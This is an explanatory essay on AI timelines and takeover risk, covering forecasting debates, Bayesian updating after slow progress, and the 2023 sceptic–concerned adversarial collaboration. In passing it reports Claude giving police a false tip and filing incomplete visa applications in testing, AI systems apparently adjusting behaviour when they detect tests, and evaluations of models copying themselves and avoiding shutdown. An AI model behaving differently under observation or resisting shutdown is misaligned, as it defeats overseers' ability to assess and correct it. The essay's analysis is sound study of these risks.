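Whether people are adopting AI slowly by historical standards is less clear. Within two years of its first mass-market product, generative AI had reached twice the share of American adults that personal computers had reached in three years. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in a 2025 essay that a computer cost far more than a chatbot, and that the comparison ignores how many hours people spend using each one. They think generative AI adoption may have been slower than PC adoption after accounting for these differences.

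Weak productivity figures fit their prediction that adoption would take decades. But the figures are poor evidence that AI itself is improving slowly, because an AI can prove a famous theorem without noticeably raising GDP.

### Signs of dangerous behaviour

A takeover would require AI that is able to defeat human control and tries to do so. The evidence about ability became much stronger at the start of December 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, notes that the network had no active defenders, that the models' safeguards were off, and that a setup error had given them extra access at the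 start. The models were also doing what the testers had asked, so the result doesn't show what they would do unprompted.

Evidence about unprompted behaviour is more mixed. In October 2026, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions Claude had taken during tests and internal use. According to AI Forecast Ledger, Claude had given Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide and submitted incomplete visa applications through a US government website. In response, Anthropic cut its internal tests off from the live internet. Neither action looks like a bid for power, but both affected people outside the company. The CRUX study is somewhat reassuring because its agents did not hide or misrepresent their experiments, and they tended to abandon exciting claims in favour of duller negative results.

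Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the system can recognise the test, and Kirgis and colleagues had told their agents that they were being tested. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports on a November 2026 lecture in Toronto by Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and once led alignment research at OpenAI. He said that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and that they already adjust their behaviour to what they think the tester wants. If he is right, tests of behaviour will become harder to interpret as the systems improve, while tests of ability may not.

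### A sceptical prediction about forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained human forecasters at predicting political events, because they think chance limits how accurate such forecasts can be and people are already near that limit. Few sceptical arguments about AI's ultimate abilities lead to a prediction that anyone can check so soon.

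The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best bots, on a scale where zero means they did equally well. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored about −20, well behind the professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they reached −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. The professionals' remaining lead was far too small to distinguish from luck.

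In September 2026, AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before. Agence France-Presse covered the result in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. A third comparison, the ForecastBench benchmark, measures AI systems against superforecasters. These are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from three developers that were statistically level with superforecasters.

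Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, disputed the July result in *Not So Fast*. It said that in its own work for clients, admittedly a small sample, language models had not matched its forecasters. It also argued that an AI that relies on prediction markets will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even when the market is overreacting to news. The Forecasting Research Institute had itself warned that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

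None of this refutes what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, which was that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people. A tie is consistent with that. The Metaculus Cup comes closest to a refutation, but it was one contest, and luck strongly affects who finishes first in a big field. In the summer comparison, four of the ten professionals scored higher than every individual bot. Only the best bots were competitive, since a team made up of all 274 scored about −12. Narayanan and Kapoor would also want to compare bots with people who use bots, as they do for other kinds of work.

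The results do refute a more confident form of scepticism. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who has been working with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He had changed his mind by August 2026, when he wrote *Tetlock Among the Machines*. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) goes further and says that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional forecasting questions. He says conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, remain a challenge.

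The next few seasons will be a better test of the theory behind the prediction. If chance limits everyone to near the present human level, the bots should stay roughly where they are. If they clearly outperform the professionals, people were further from the limit than Narayanan and Kapoor thought, and their reason for expecting a ceiling in other fields would be weaker. The small gain between spring and summer fits either outcome.

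### How "long timelines" became short

Even people who think AGI is far off now expect it sooner than they used to. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* summarises this change, which Helen Toner described in her 2025 essay *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. Before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, a short timeline meant 10 to 20 years, and that was considered alarming. People with long timelines saw no sign that AGI would arrive in the next 30 years, or perhaps even this century. Now many committed supporters of long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years.

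Forecasts on Metaculus moved even further. Forethought cites a graph by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in which the average expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about five over five years. Five years of that fall came from time passing, and the other 40 or so came from forecasters predicting an earlier date.

Some of the movement may come from how Metaculus words its questions. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to a question on "human-machine intelligence parity", which forecasters thought 95% likely by 2040. The question defined parity by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought this made the forecast nearly useless for judging AI's effects, since passing exams is one of the things language models do best.

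Forecasters have also revised their timelines in different directions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on *AI 2027*, now gives 2030 as his median estimate for when AI will match top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. His estimates have moved somewhat later since 2023. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has much longer timelines, but his estimates have moved earlier. Forethought gives his median for the full automation of remote work as 2045. Even by that date, many people working on AI today would not have reached retirement age.

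### Christiano's warning

Christiano thinks there may be far less time than that. He opened his Toronto lectures, an annual series hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge of what happens on Earth, and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one trying to stop the US military (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026).

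He gave figures a few days later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen. He put the risk of a takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers race ahead without precautions, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. He had changed his mind partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

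A sceptic could answer that progress should be fastest in mathematics, because a computer can check the results, and that the CRUX agents failed at research whose results a computer cannot check. Christiano does not think this gap offers much protection. According to the summary that accompanies Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he argued that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could become so capable that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the most valuable knowledge comes from slow contact with the outside world, so they expect such a system to be much weaker. No experiment has yet settled who is right.

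Christiano's figures are one expert's judgement, and even by those figures a takeover in the next year is unlikely. But they are far higher than a near-term sceptic's. Someone who gives a takeover a 1% chance over the next ten years is assuming a risk of about 0.1% a year, a hundredth of Christiano's figure for the coming year.

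## What would slow progress tell us about later decades?

If Christiano is wrong and nobody has built transformative AI by December 2036, near-term sceptics would have been right about those ten years. The lack of transformative AI by then would also be some evidence about the rest of the century, but how much depends on what a person expected beforehand and on why nobody had built it.

### A letter in a desk

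*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) solves a simple problem of the same kind. Someone is looking for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk. The desk has eight drawers, and if the letter is there, each drawer is equally likely to hold it. The searcher opens the first drawer and finds nothing. The chance that the letter is anywhere in the desk falls from 80% to 78%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 10% to 11%. After seven empty drawers only one is left, and both chances are one in three.

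If *L* is the starting chance that the letter is in the desk, *n* the number of drawers and *i* the number found empty, the two chances are:

In the desk: *L*(*n* − *i*) / (*n* − *iL*)

In the next drawer: *L* / (*n* − *iL*)

Falk and colleagues gave 61 students this problem and an equivalent one about waiting for a late-night bus. Only 12 saw that the first chance falls while the second rises, and nobody got the numbers right. Some left the chance for the whole desk at 80% however many drawers were empty. Others subtracted 10 percentage points for each empty drawer, which makes the chance fall too fast.

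### First example: early, late or not this century

Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 40% chance of arriving in the next 20 years, spread evenly across them, a 40% chance of arriving in the 60 years after that, and a 20% chance of not arriving in either period. Ten years then pass without it.

| When transformative AI arrives | Her forecast now | Her forecast after ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|
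| Years 1 to 10 | 20% | 0% |
| Years 11 to 20 | 20% | 25% |
| Years 21 to 80 | 40% | 50% |
| Not within the 80 years | 20% | 25% |

Of 100 equally likely futures, the quiet decade rules out 20 and leaves 80. Transformative AI arrives by the original end date in 60 of those 80, so the chance of arrival by that date has fallen only from 80% to 75%. A forecaster who made the students' mistake would have subtracted 20 points and said 60%.

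The chance she gives the next decade has risen from 20% to 25%, because the same 20 futures now make up a larger share of those that remain. She could therefore be more worried about the coming decade than she was about the last one, and less sure that transformative AI will arrive by the end date.

If transformative AI was not going to arrive within the 80 years, a quiet first decade was certain. If it was going to arrive, a quiet first decade had a 75% chance, because a quarter of the probability of arrival fell in those ten years. A quiet first decade therefore lowers the odds of arrival within the 80 years from 4:1 to 3:1 (4 × 0.75 = 3).

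More years without arrival would lower the figure further, but slowly. The chance of arrival by the end date would be 67% after 20 such years, and would fall to 50% only after 50. The chance of arrival in the next decade would also stop rising, dropping to 11% after 20 years, because she had thought arrival less likely in each of the later decades.

A forecaster who had put the whole 80% into the first 20 years would have to change her mind much faster, because quiet years are strong evidence only against forecasts that something would probably happen in them. Ten quiet years would take her from 80% to 67%, and ten more would take her to zero.

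For this reason, near-term sceptics learn very little about later decades from being right. Justin Helps gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 and 70% by 2100. If 2040 comes without one and he learns nothing else, his figure for 2100 should fall from 70% to about 68%. The change is small because he already thought a catastrophe by 2040 was unlikely.

### Second example: an unknown hazard

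The first forecaster spread her belief over dates. Suppose a second forecaster is instead unsure how hard the problem is, and splits his belief equally between two views. Transformative AI has a hazard rate of 5% a year on one view and only 0.1% a year on the other.

At the 5% rate, the chance of arrival within 50 years is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. At the 0.1% rate, it is about 5%. He considers the two views equally likely, so his own estimate is the average, about 49%.

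Ten quiet years have a probability of 0.95¹⁰, about 0.60, on the first view and 0.999¹⁰, about 0.99, on the second. His belief in the first view should therefore fall from one half to:

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.99) ≈ 0.38

His probability of arrival in the following 50 years is now 0.38 × 92% plus 0.62 × 5%, or about 38%. The fall from 49% is larger than the first forecaster's, but 38% is still far too high to call arrival very unlikely. After 20 years without arrival, his probability for the next 50 would be 28%, and after 50 years without arrival it would be 11%.

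This time the chance for the next decade falls too, from about 21% to 16%. Falk and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a drunk man tries the keys on a ring in the dark and forgets which ones he has tried. His failures bring him no closer to the right key, and each one makes it more likely that he has the wrong ring. Real research is probably somewhere between the two cases, since researchers rule out methods that fail, but nobody has a list of all the methods to try.

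The update was large because the two rates were far apart and one of them was high. If he had been undecided between 1% and 0.1% a year, ten quiet years would have moved his 50-year figure only from 22% to 21%. Muehlhauser and Salamon made a similar point in 2012, in a passage that the online edition of Falk and colleagues reproduces. They treated the arrival of AI as a coin toss repeated once a year since the field began. If each toss had a 10% chance of coming up "AI", the probability of 56 years without it would be only 0.3%. But those 56 years are almost no evidence about whether to expect AI in 200 years or in two million.

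### What decades of failure have shown so far

The field of AI dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so its researchers have already had a long wait. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked what someone should have believed by 2021 if they had spent that whole period in isolation. Each year this person would have heard how much effort was going into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI, but nothing else about what AI could do. Davidson defined AGI as software able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and as cheaply.

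The model treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. The simplest way to estimate that chance is Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures in a row. After 64 failed years this is 1 in 66, which gives AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. Davidson rejected this estimate because the rule also implies a 50% chance of success in the first year, which nobody should have believed in 1956.

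He replaced the 50% with a first-year chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, based on how often ambitious research fields reach their goals and how rarely a technology transforms work and society. In his preferred version, a first-year chance of 1 in *X* becomes 1 in (*X* + *n*) after *n* failures. He also tested the case where the person starts with a 20% belief that AGI is impossible.

| Chance of AGI in the first year | Chance for the next year after 64 failures, if AGI is possible | Belief that AGI is impossible, starting from 20% |
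|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,064 | 21% |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 364 | 23% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 164 | 29% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 74 | 67% |

In the first row, 64 years of failure have barely changed the estimate. A sceptic who starts there now gives AGI only about a 1.5% chance by 2036, but would have been nearly as sceptical in 1956. Davidson concluded that anyone who gives AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036 on these grounds is relying mainly on the belief that it was always going to take hundreds or thousands of years. In the last row, failure is strong evidence that AGI is impossible, but only for someone who had expected success within a decade or so.

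His own central estimates were 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. They are now mainly of historical interest, because the model deliberately ignores what AI systems can do and he published it before ChatGPT appeared. His account of how much a failure should count does not depend on those estimates.

### Evidence of delay and evidence of impossibility

In all these calculations, delay lowers the long-run chance of takeover only to the extent that it is evidence for "never", or "too late to make a difference", over "late". The reason for the delay therefore matters a great deal, and we can't infer it from the passage of time alone.

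Davidson's model can account for why progress was slow. A trial could be a fixed percentage increase in the total work researchers have done, or in the computing power used to train the largest systems, rather than a year. If a trial is a doubling of computing power, a decade with ten doublings contains ten failures, while a decade with one doubling contains one.

Suppose a chip shortage limits a decade of research to one ordinary year's work, transformative AI does not arrive, and research then resumes at its usual pace. The second forecaster's probability that transformative AI arrives in the next 50 years falls only from 49% to 47%. If investment had instead allowed 20 ordinary years of work in that decade and transformative AI still had not arrived, his probability would be 28%.

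A funding slump, a war over Taiwan that cut off the supply of advanced chips, or an international agreement to stop building larger systems would mostly postpone the arrival of advanced AI. Any of these would lower the chance of arrival by 2050, because less work would get done before then, but would give almost no reason to think the work could not succeed once it resumed.

Stalled progress despite growing investment is much better evidence. If companies kept doubling the computing power they used while their systems stopped improving, the most natural explanation would be that the method had reached its limit. That would be strong evidence against the view that the method is enough, but weaker evidence against transformative AI by some other route, so it might move more belief to "late" than to "never". Newport and Benson-Tilsen both expect present methods to fall short, but neither concludes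 that every method will.

A stall in progress might also cause a slump in funding, if investors left because the systems had stopped improving. In that case, most of the evidence would come from the years before the money ran out, and the years afterwards would add little, however many there were.

Continued investment does not show that success is near either. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2024) models a researcher who chooses which of several projects to fund in each period, when at most one of them can succeed. It shows that if such a search is worth starting, it is best to continue until it succeeds, even though it may never succeed. A company could therefore rationally spend money on AGI for decades even if AGI is unattainable.

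Researchers could distinguish late from never more clearly if they could explain why systems stop at a certain level and show that the explanation covers every method. A proof of impossibility would settle the matter. People failed for centuries to build both flying machines and perpetual-motion machines, and the failures alone did not show that only one was impossible. Physicists could dismiss perpetual motion because they found laws that forbid it. Nobody has found such a law for AI, and human brains show that matter can support human-level intelligence. A proof would have to concern abilities beyond that level, or the resources needed to reach it in a machine.

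Opening a drawer either reveals the letter or doesn't, but AI systems can get much better without becoming transformative. If they learned to run factories and manage research projects over a decade, yet still fell short, several possible barriers would be gone. A forecaster could then be more confident that transformative AI will arrive eventually.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

A person whose forecast covers many decades has less to revise after a decade of slow progress. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, thinks everyone should have a forecast of this kind. He argues for this in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought.

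Ord's first reason is that well-informed people from different fields give very different dates. Someone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that most of them are mistaken. Ord thinks nobody is in a good position to assume that, since an equally informed colleague will be closer to the truth about half the time.

His second reason is that individual experts are much less certain than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of his forecast, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that his 80% interval for superintelligence is even wider, from 2027 to 2195.

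Ord defines transformative AI as AI that is capable of a takeover and is doubling the speed of scientific and technological progress. His median estimate for its arrival is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He had not changed the median by July 2026, when Wiblin (2026) interviewed him in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*.

He gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2038. If it has not arrived by then, the probability of each later outcome doubles. The 10% that he reserved for dates more than a century away, or for never, would become 20%, and his chance of arrival by 2126 would fall from 90% to 80%.

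Ord told Wiblin that if larger systems have not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, that may mean researchers need new concepts. Like Demski, he thinks growth in computing power may slow, partly because companies cannot keep redirecting existing chip production to AI. If growth does slow, a period in the 2030s without extremely powerful AI would contain fewer failed trials than the same number of years at today's pace, and would therefore be weaker evidence that it is impossible.

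Kokotajlo worries that people will draw the wrong lesson much sooner. Many readers took *AI 2027* as a firm prediction, and he expects some to declare its whole outlook discredited when 2027 ends. His current forecast is that such AI probably won't exist by the end of 2028. Its absence then should lower his long-run figures a little, but it would not show that he had been wrong.

People may not agree on whether a decade has been quiet under Ord's definition. A commenter on his essay objected that nobody knows how to check whether AI "could take over from humanity", and that people might argue for years about whether it already could. Ord accepted that the threshold is vague, but he wants to know when safety work must be finished. If he forecast a more measurable event, such as AI being able to do 99% of remote jobs, he thinks he would also have to forecast how that event relates to the deadline.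 His choice makes sense for planning, but it makes the forecast harder to learn from, because the clearest proof that AI had crossed the threshold would be a takeover.

The argument from disagreement has a weakness too. On this argument, people should spread their belief across the views of informed people, but it includes no standard for who counts as informed.

### The exchange under Chappell's post

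That question came up in January 2026 under a post by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2026), *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*. Chappell thinks artificial superintelligence is only a matter of time, because no principle rules it out. He also thinks anyone who is reasonably uncertain should assign at least a 1% chance to its arriving within five years.

A commenter called fergusq, who works as an AI researcher, rejected the 1% figure. Fergusq argued that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so each decade should start with a very small chance, "way less than 1%". Only strong evidence could raise that chance for the present decade, and fergusq saw almost none. In fergusq's view, language models lack abilities that general intelligence would need, such as noticing what they cannot do and efficiently learning it, so progress with them is not progress towards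 general intelligence.

Chappell replied that superintelligence is much more likely to arrive in a decade when AI progress has already surprised almost everyone and a fair number of experts think it could come soon. He thought it unlikely to arrive before any such signs, or centuries after them. If it has not arrived within a century of the first impressive progress, he would think it more likely to be unachievable.

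The critic answered that the progress was less impressive than it looked. Neural networks and the main techniques for training them are decades old, and the only major invention of the past decade was the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Having made a lot of progress does not show that little remains to be done. In 1843 Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerating what the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, could do. Nobody built a general-purpose electronic computer for another hundred years.

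The example supports the critic on timing, since rapid early progress can come long before the result. But someone in 1860 who concluded from the first quiet years that general-purpose computers were impossible would have been wrong, and a far-future sceptic relies on the same inference.

Chappell conceded that people in Lovelace's time could have been about 99% sure of hitting an obstacle soon, and defended only the remaining 1%. He asked whether the present would rank among the 50 or 100 greatest periods of progress in computer science before superintelligence, and found it incredible that anyone would say no.

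If every decade has the 0.1% chance of superintelligence that the critic starts from, the chance for a whole century is only about 1%, and it would take almost 7,000 years for its arrival to become more likely than not. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few centuries cannot give every decade such a low chance. They must think that some decades are much likelier than others, which brings back Chappell's question of which decades those are.

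Ord had raised a more general objection to flat priors years earlier, in reply to MacAskill (2019), *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*. MacAskill had argued that any given century is extremely unlikely to be the most influential one, because there may be so many centuries. Ord answered that some events can happen only once. If such an event has the same chance in each century until it happens, it is more likely to happen in an early century than a late one, so the prior should decline over time instead of staying flat. MacAskill objected that the answer then depends heavily on whether the counting starts with the first humans, the industrial revolution or the computer. Davidson had to make the same choice, and started in 1956.

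David Mathers, who works on AI forecasting, made a less ambitious calculation in the same exchange. If superintelligence, or something near it, has a 25% chance of arriving in the next hundred years, an even split gives 2.5% per decade. Dividing that by five for the coming decade still leaves 0.5%. He admitted that 25% might be far too high. He mainly argued that the critic's judgement of the technology might be mistaken, and that the disagreement of credible experts should reduce anyone's confidence. The critic wanted arguments and evidence from those experts, and noted that AI companies have strong financial reasons to say that AGI is close.

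Another commenter, Yarrow Bouchard, complained that no outcome could refute a claim such as "a 2% chance in the next decade". After ten quiet years, people who had said 2%, 20% or 60% could all maintain that they had been right. This is true of any single forecast, but a quiet decade would still favour some forecasts over others. A forecast of 2% gives a quiet decade a 98% chance, and a forecast of 60% gives it a 40% chance, so the evidence would favour the first by about two and a half to one. It would barely distinguish a forecast of 2% from one of 0.002%.

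A quiet decade would weaken Chappell's view more than the critic's. Chappell expects arrival to cluster in the period after surprising progress, so each quiet decade in that period would noticeably reduce his probability, and he has said that a century of them would make him suspect that arrival is impossible. The critic gives arrival almost no chance in the coming decade, so a quiet one would barely change the critic's estimate.

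### Arrival is not takeover

All these figures except Justin Helps's are for the arrival of transformative AI or something close to it. The chance of a takeover by some date is the chance that transformative AI arrives by then, multiplied by the chance of a takeover by then if it does. A delay can change both numbers, and the second could change more.

Extra years could make a takeover less likely by giving people time to prepare. Ord suspects that if transformative AI arrived by 2028, it would be because a company had recklessly set off recursive self-improvement. Slower progress would leave more room for institutions and treaties. It would also let people see weaker systems cause harm before stronger ones existed, as happened with cars and guns. He thinks an agreement between the United States and China would become more plausible as the danger became visible in existing systems.

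These benefits depend on how AI progresses during the delay. Ten years of steady improvement would provide the warnings Ord describes, but ten years of stagnation followed by a sudden breakthrough would provide few, and governments might have lost interest by then. Ord fears that people who warn about AI will lose influence if many years pass without the effects they described.

A breakthrough might also produce an unfamiliar kind of machine. Today's leading systems do much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can read. Ord regards this as an extraordinary and unexpected advantage for safety, and a system built on a different principle might not share it. If so, some of the safety methods developed for language models would no longer apply. If a chip shortage caused the delay, safety researchers would have more time with machines they already understand, but a delay that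 ended only with a new method might not give them that.

The first forecaster's quiet decade lowered her estimate of the chance that transformative AI would arrive from 80% to 75%. Suppose she had thought that, if it arrived, it had a 20% chance of leading to a takeover by the end date. Her overall estimate for a takeover was then 16%, and it falls to 15% if the 20% stays the same. If people use the ten years well enough to halve the 20%, her overall estimate falls to 7.5%. But if they use the time badly, a rise from 20% to just over 21% is enough to cancel the effect of the delay.

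## What do sceptical forecasters expect in the long run?

Someone who expects no AI takeover this century could hold almost any view about the next, and few sceptics state theirs. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked eleven sceptics for long-run forecasts. Their median forecasts were a 0.12% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, and a 30% chance that it does severe harm of some kind within a thousand years. These figures differ partly because the second covers a longer period and partly because the two forecasts are about different outcomes.

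### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, with 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts, all of whom had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. To find them, the researchers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

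Participants made forecasts and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, they also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which each tried to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The median forecast for an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end among the sceptics, and fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously. Final forecasts varied widely within each group, from 0.0001% to 2% among the sceptics and from 2.4% to 55% among the concerned.

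The project defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as human extinction or a collapse to fewer than a million people or less than $1 trillion of yearly output for at least a million years. A takeover that left billions of people alive under the control of machines would probably not count. One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers that people survive. The sceptics' 0.12% is therefore not a forecast of takeover, which they might have rated more likely.

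Critics of the earlier tournament had suspected that the two sides did not understand each other. Rosenberg and colleagues found little sign of this, since each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other would have. Misunderstanding may matter more outside this select group. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that the least concerned were the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety.

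Both groups in the collaboration thought that a long chain of specific events is unlikely to happen, but they disagreed about which outcome required one. The sceptics thought extinction did, because a machine would have to become extremely capable, turn against people, defeat every attempt to stop it and then reach even the most remote communities. The concerned participants thought survival did, and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The sceptics also gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems first.

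### What could change their minds by 2030?

The participants' main task was to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the two groups' views closer together. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. For each of the most promising questions, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if the answer was yes.

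For the best question, participants forecast whether METR, or a similar organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. Rosenberg and colleagues worked through the effect on a typical pair, a sceptic they called Blake and a concerned participant they called Yael.

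| | Blake's forecast | Yael's forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer is known | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake thought a yes was 15% likely and Yael thought it was 31.5% likely. The researchers combined these into a probability of about 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points. Rosenberg and colleagues use a different formula for disagreement and get 21.48, about 5% less than the original gap.

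A yes would widen the gap between this pair, and a no would narrow it only because Yael would worry less. Among the sceptics as a whole, a yes would raise the median forecast from 0.1% to 1%, which would barely affect a gap of more than 20 points. The median sceptic also thought a yes was only 1% likely.

A forecast as low as 0.1% also limits how much a person can expect to change their mind. A consistent forecaster at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance of later moving to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. People who expect the danger well after 2030, if at all, would hardly change their forecasts if the years until then were uneventful.

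Each group responded most to people who already shared its views. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more by 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano, would say that they had halved their estimates of the risk. The median sceptic would not have changed their forecast in response to those researchers, so that question would be expected to widen the disagreement by about 10%.

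The median sceptic gave a 2% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median concerned participant gave 43%. If that happened, ten of the 22 participants would become more worried about a catastrophe, eight would become less worried, and four would not change their forecasts. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

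### Forecasts for the next thousand years

The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the long run. The median probability of powerful AI by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. Rosenberg and colleagues defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms people at the mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Most of these sceptics therefore expected very capable machines within the lifetime of people already born.

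At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of severe outcomes over the next thousand years.

| When AI causes a severe outcome | Sceptics' median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At some time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The first three rows do not add up to the last because each figure is the median of a separate set of answers.

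The concerned participants placed nearly all of the danger in this century. The sceptics saw more risk than the concerned group did from 2100 onwards, and their estimate for the 22nd century was four times as high. As a group, the sceptics were therefore not far-future sceptics about severe harm from AI, and they mostly disagreed with the concerned group about when it would happen.

That comparison does not apply directly to takeover. The severe outcomes included extinction and the loss of half the world's population, but also a fall in well-being with no mass death. In the median country, people's average rating of their own lives on a scale from 0 to 10 would have to fall below 4, from about 5.7 in 2020 to 2022. People could cause this without an AI takeover by using AI to run an oppressive surveillance state.

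The rise in the sceptics' median from 0.12% to 30% reflects both a wider set of outcomes and a longer period. For the period before 2100, switching from existential catastrophe to the wider set raises the median from 0.12% to 7.6%, a more than sixtyfold increase. Extending the period to a thousand years then multiplies it by about four.

Most of the 7.6% comes from outcomes that people would survive. The sceptics gave a median probability of 4% to a collapse in well-being by 2100 caused by deliberate misuse, and 2.5% to one caused by AI acting without human direction. Their medians for the three kinds of extinction in the survey added up to less than 0.1%. Nobody can tell from these answers how much of the 30% is takeover.

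A 30% chance over a thousand years also sounds more alarming than the same risk does century by century. If the hazard were constant, the chance in each of the ten centuries would be:

1 − 0.7^(1/10) ≈ 3.5%

At that rate, the chance of a severe outcome between 2023 and 2100 would be a little under 3%. The sceptics gave 7.6%, so they did not spread the danger evenly over time, though they spread it much more evenly than the concerned group did. The sceptics' medians imply a hazard of about 0.10% a year until 2100, 0.14% a year in the 22nd century and 0.035% a year after that. These figures are rough because they combine medians from different questions, but even the sceptics seem to expect the danger to peak within the next two centuries.

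Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when, if ever, AI would displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". This would require AI to dominate people at least as thoroughly as people dominated other animals in 2023. The median date was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never", which the researchers took to mean that they gave displacement less than a 50% chance of ever happening.

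This question comes closest to takeover of any in the project, but it does not specify whether people object. People might hand over power willingly or gradually merge with machines, and some participants did not see displacement as bad. A date of 2450 therefore does not mean that the median sceptic expects a takeover in that year.

The sceptics expected powerful AI by 2100, but they also expected a delay of about 350 years before it displaced anyone. To find out why, the researchers read the sceptics' reasoning and interviewed three of them. Some, citing self-driving cars, thought important tasks would still need people even after AI could do 95% of mental work. Others said machines would take much longer to master physical work, or that people might decide not to use powerful AI widely. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used,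 compared with 4% in the other group.

These are mostly reasons to expect delay. A sceptic whom the researchers called James said he would see the risk very differently if the question were about the next few centuries instead of this century. Other sceptics had reasons that did not depend on timing. They expected AI to remain a tool without aims of its own, or expected people and other AI systems to keep it under control.

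### The 2022 tournament

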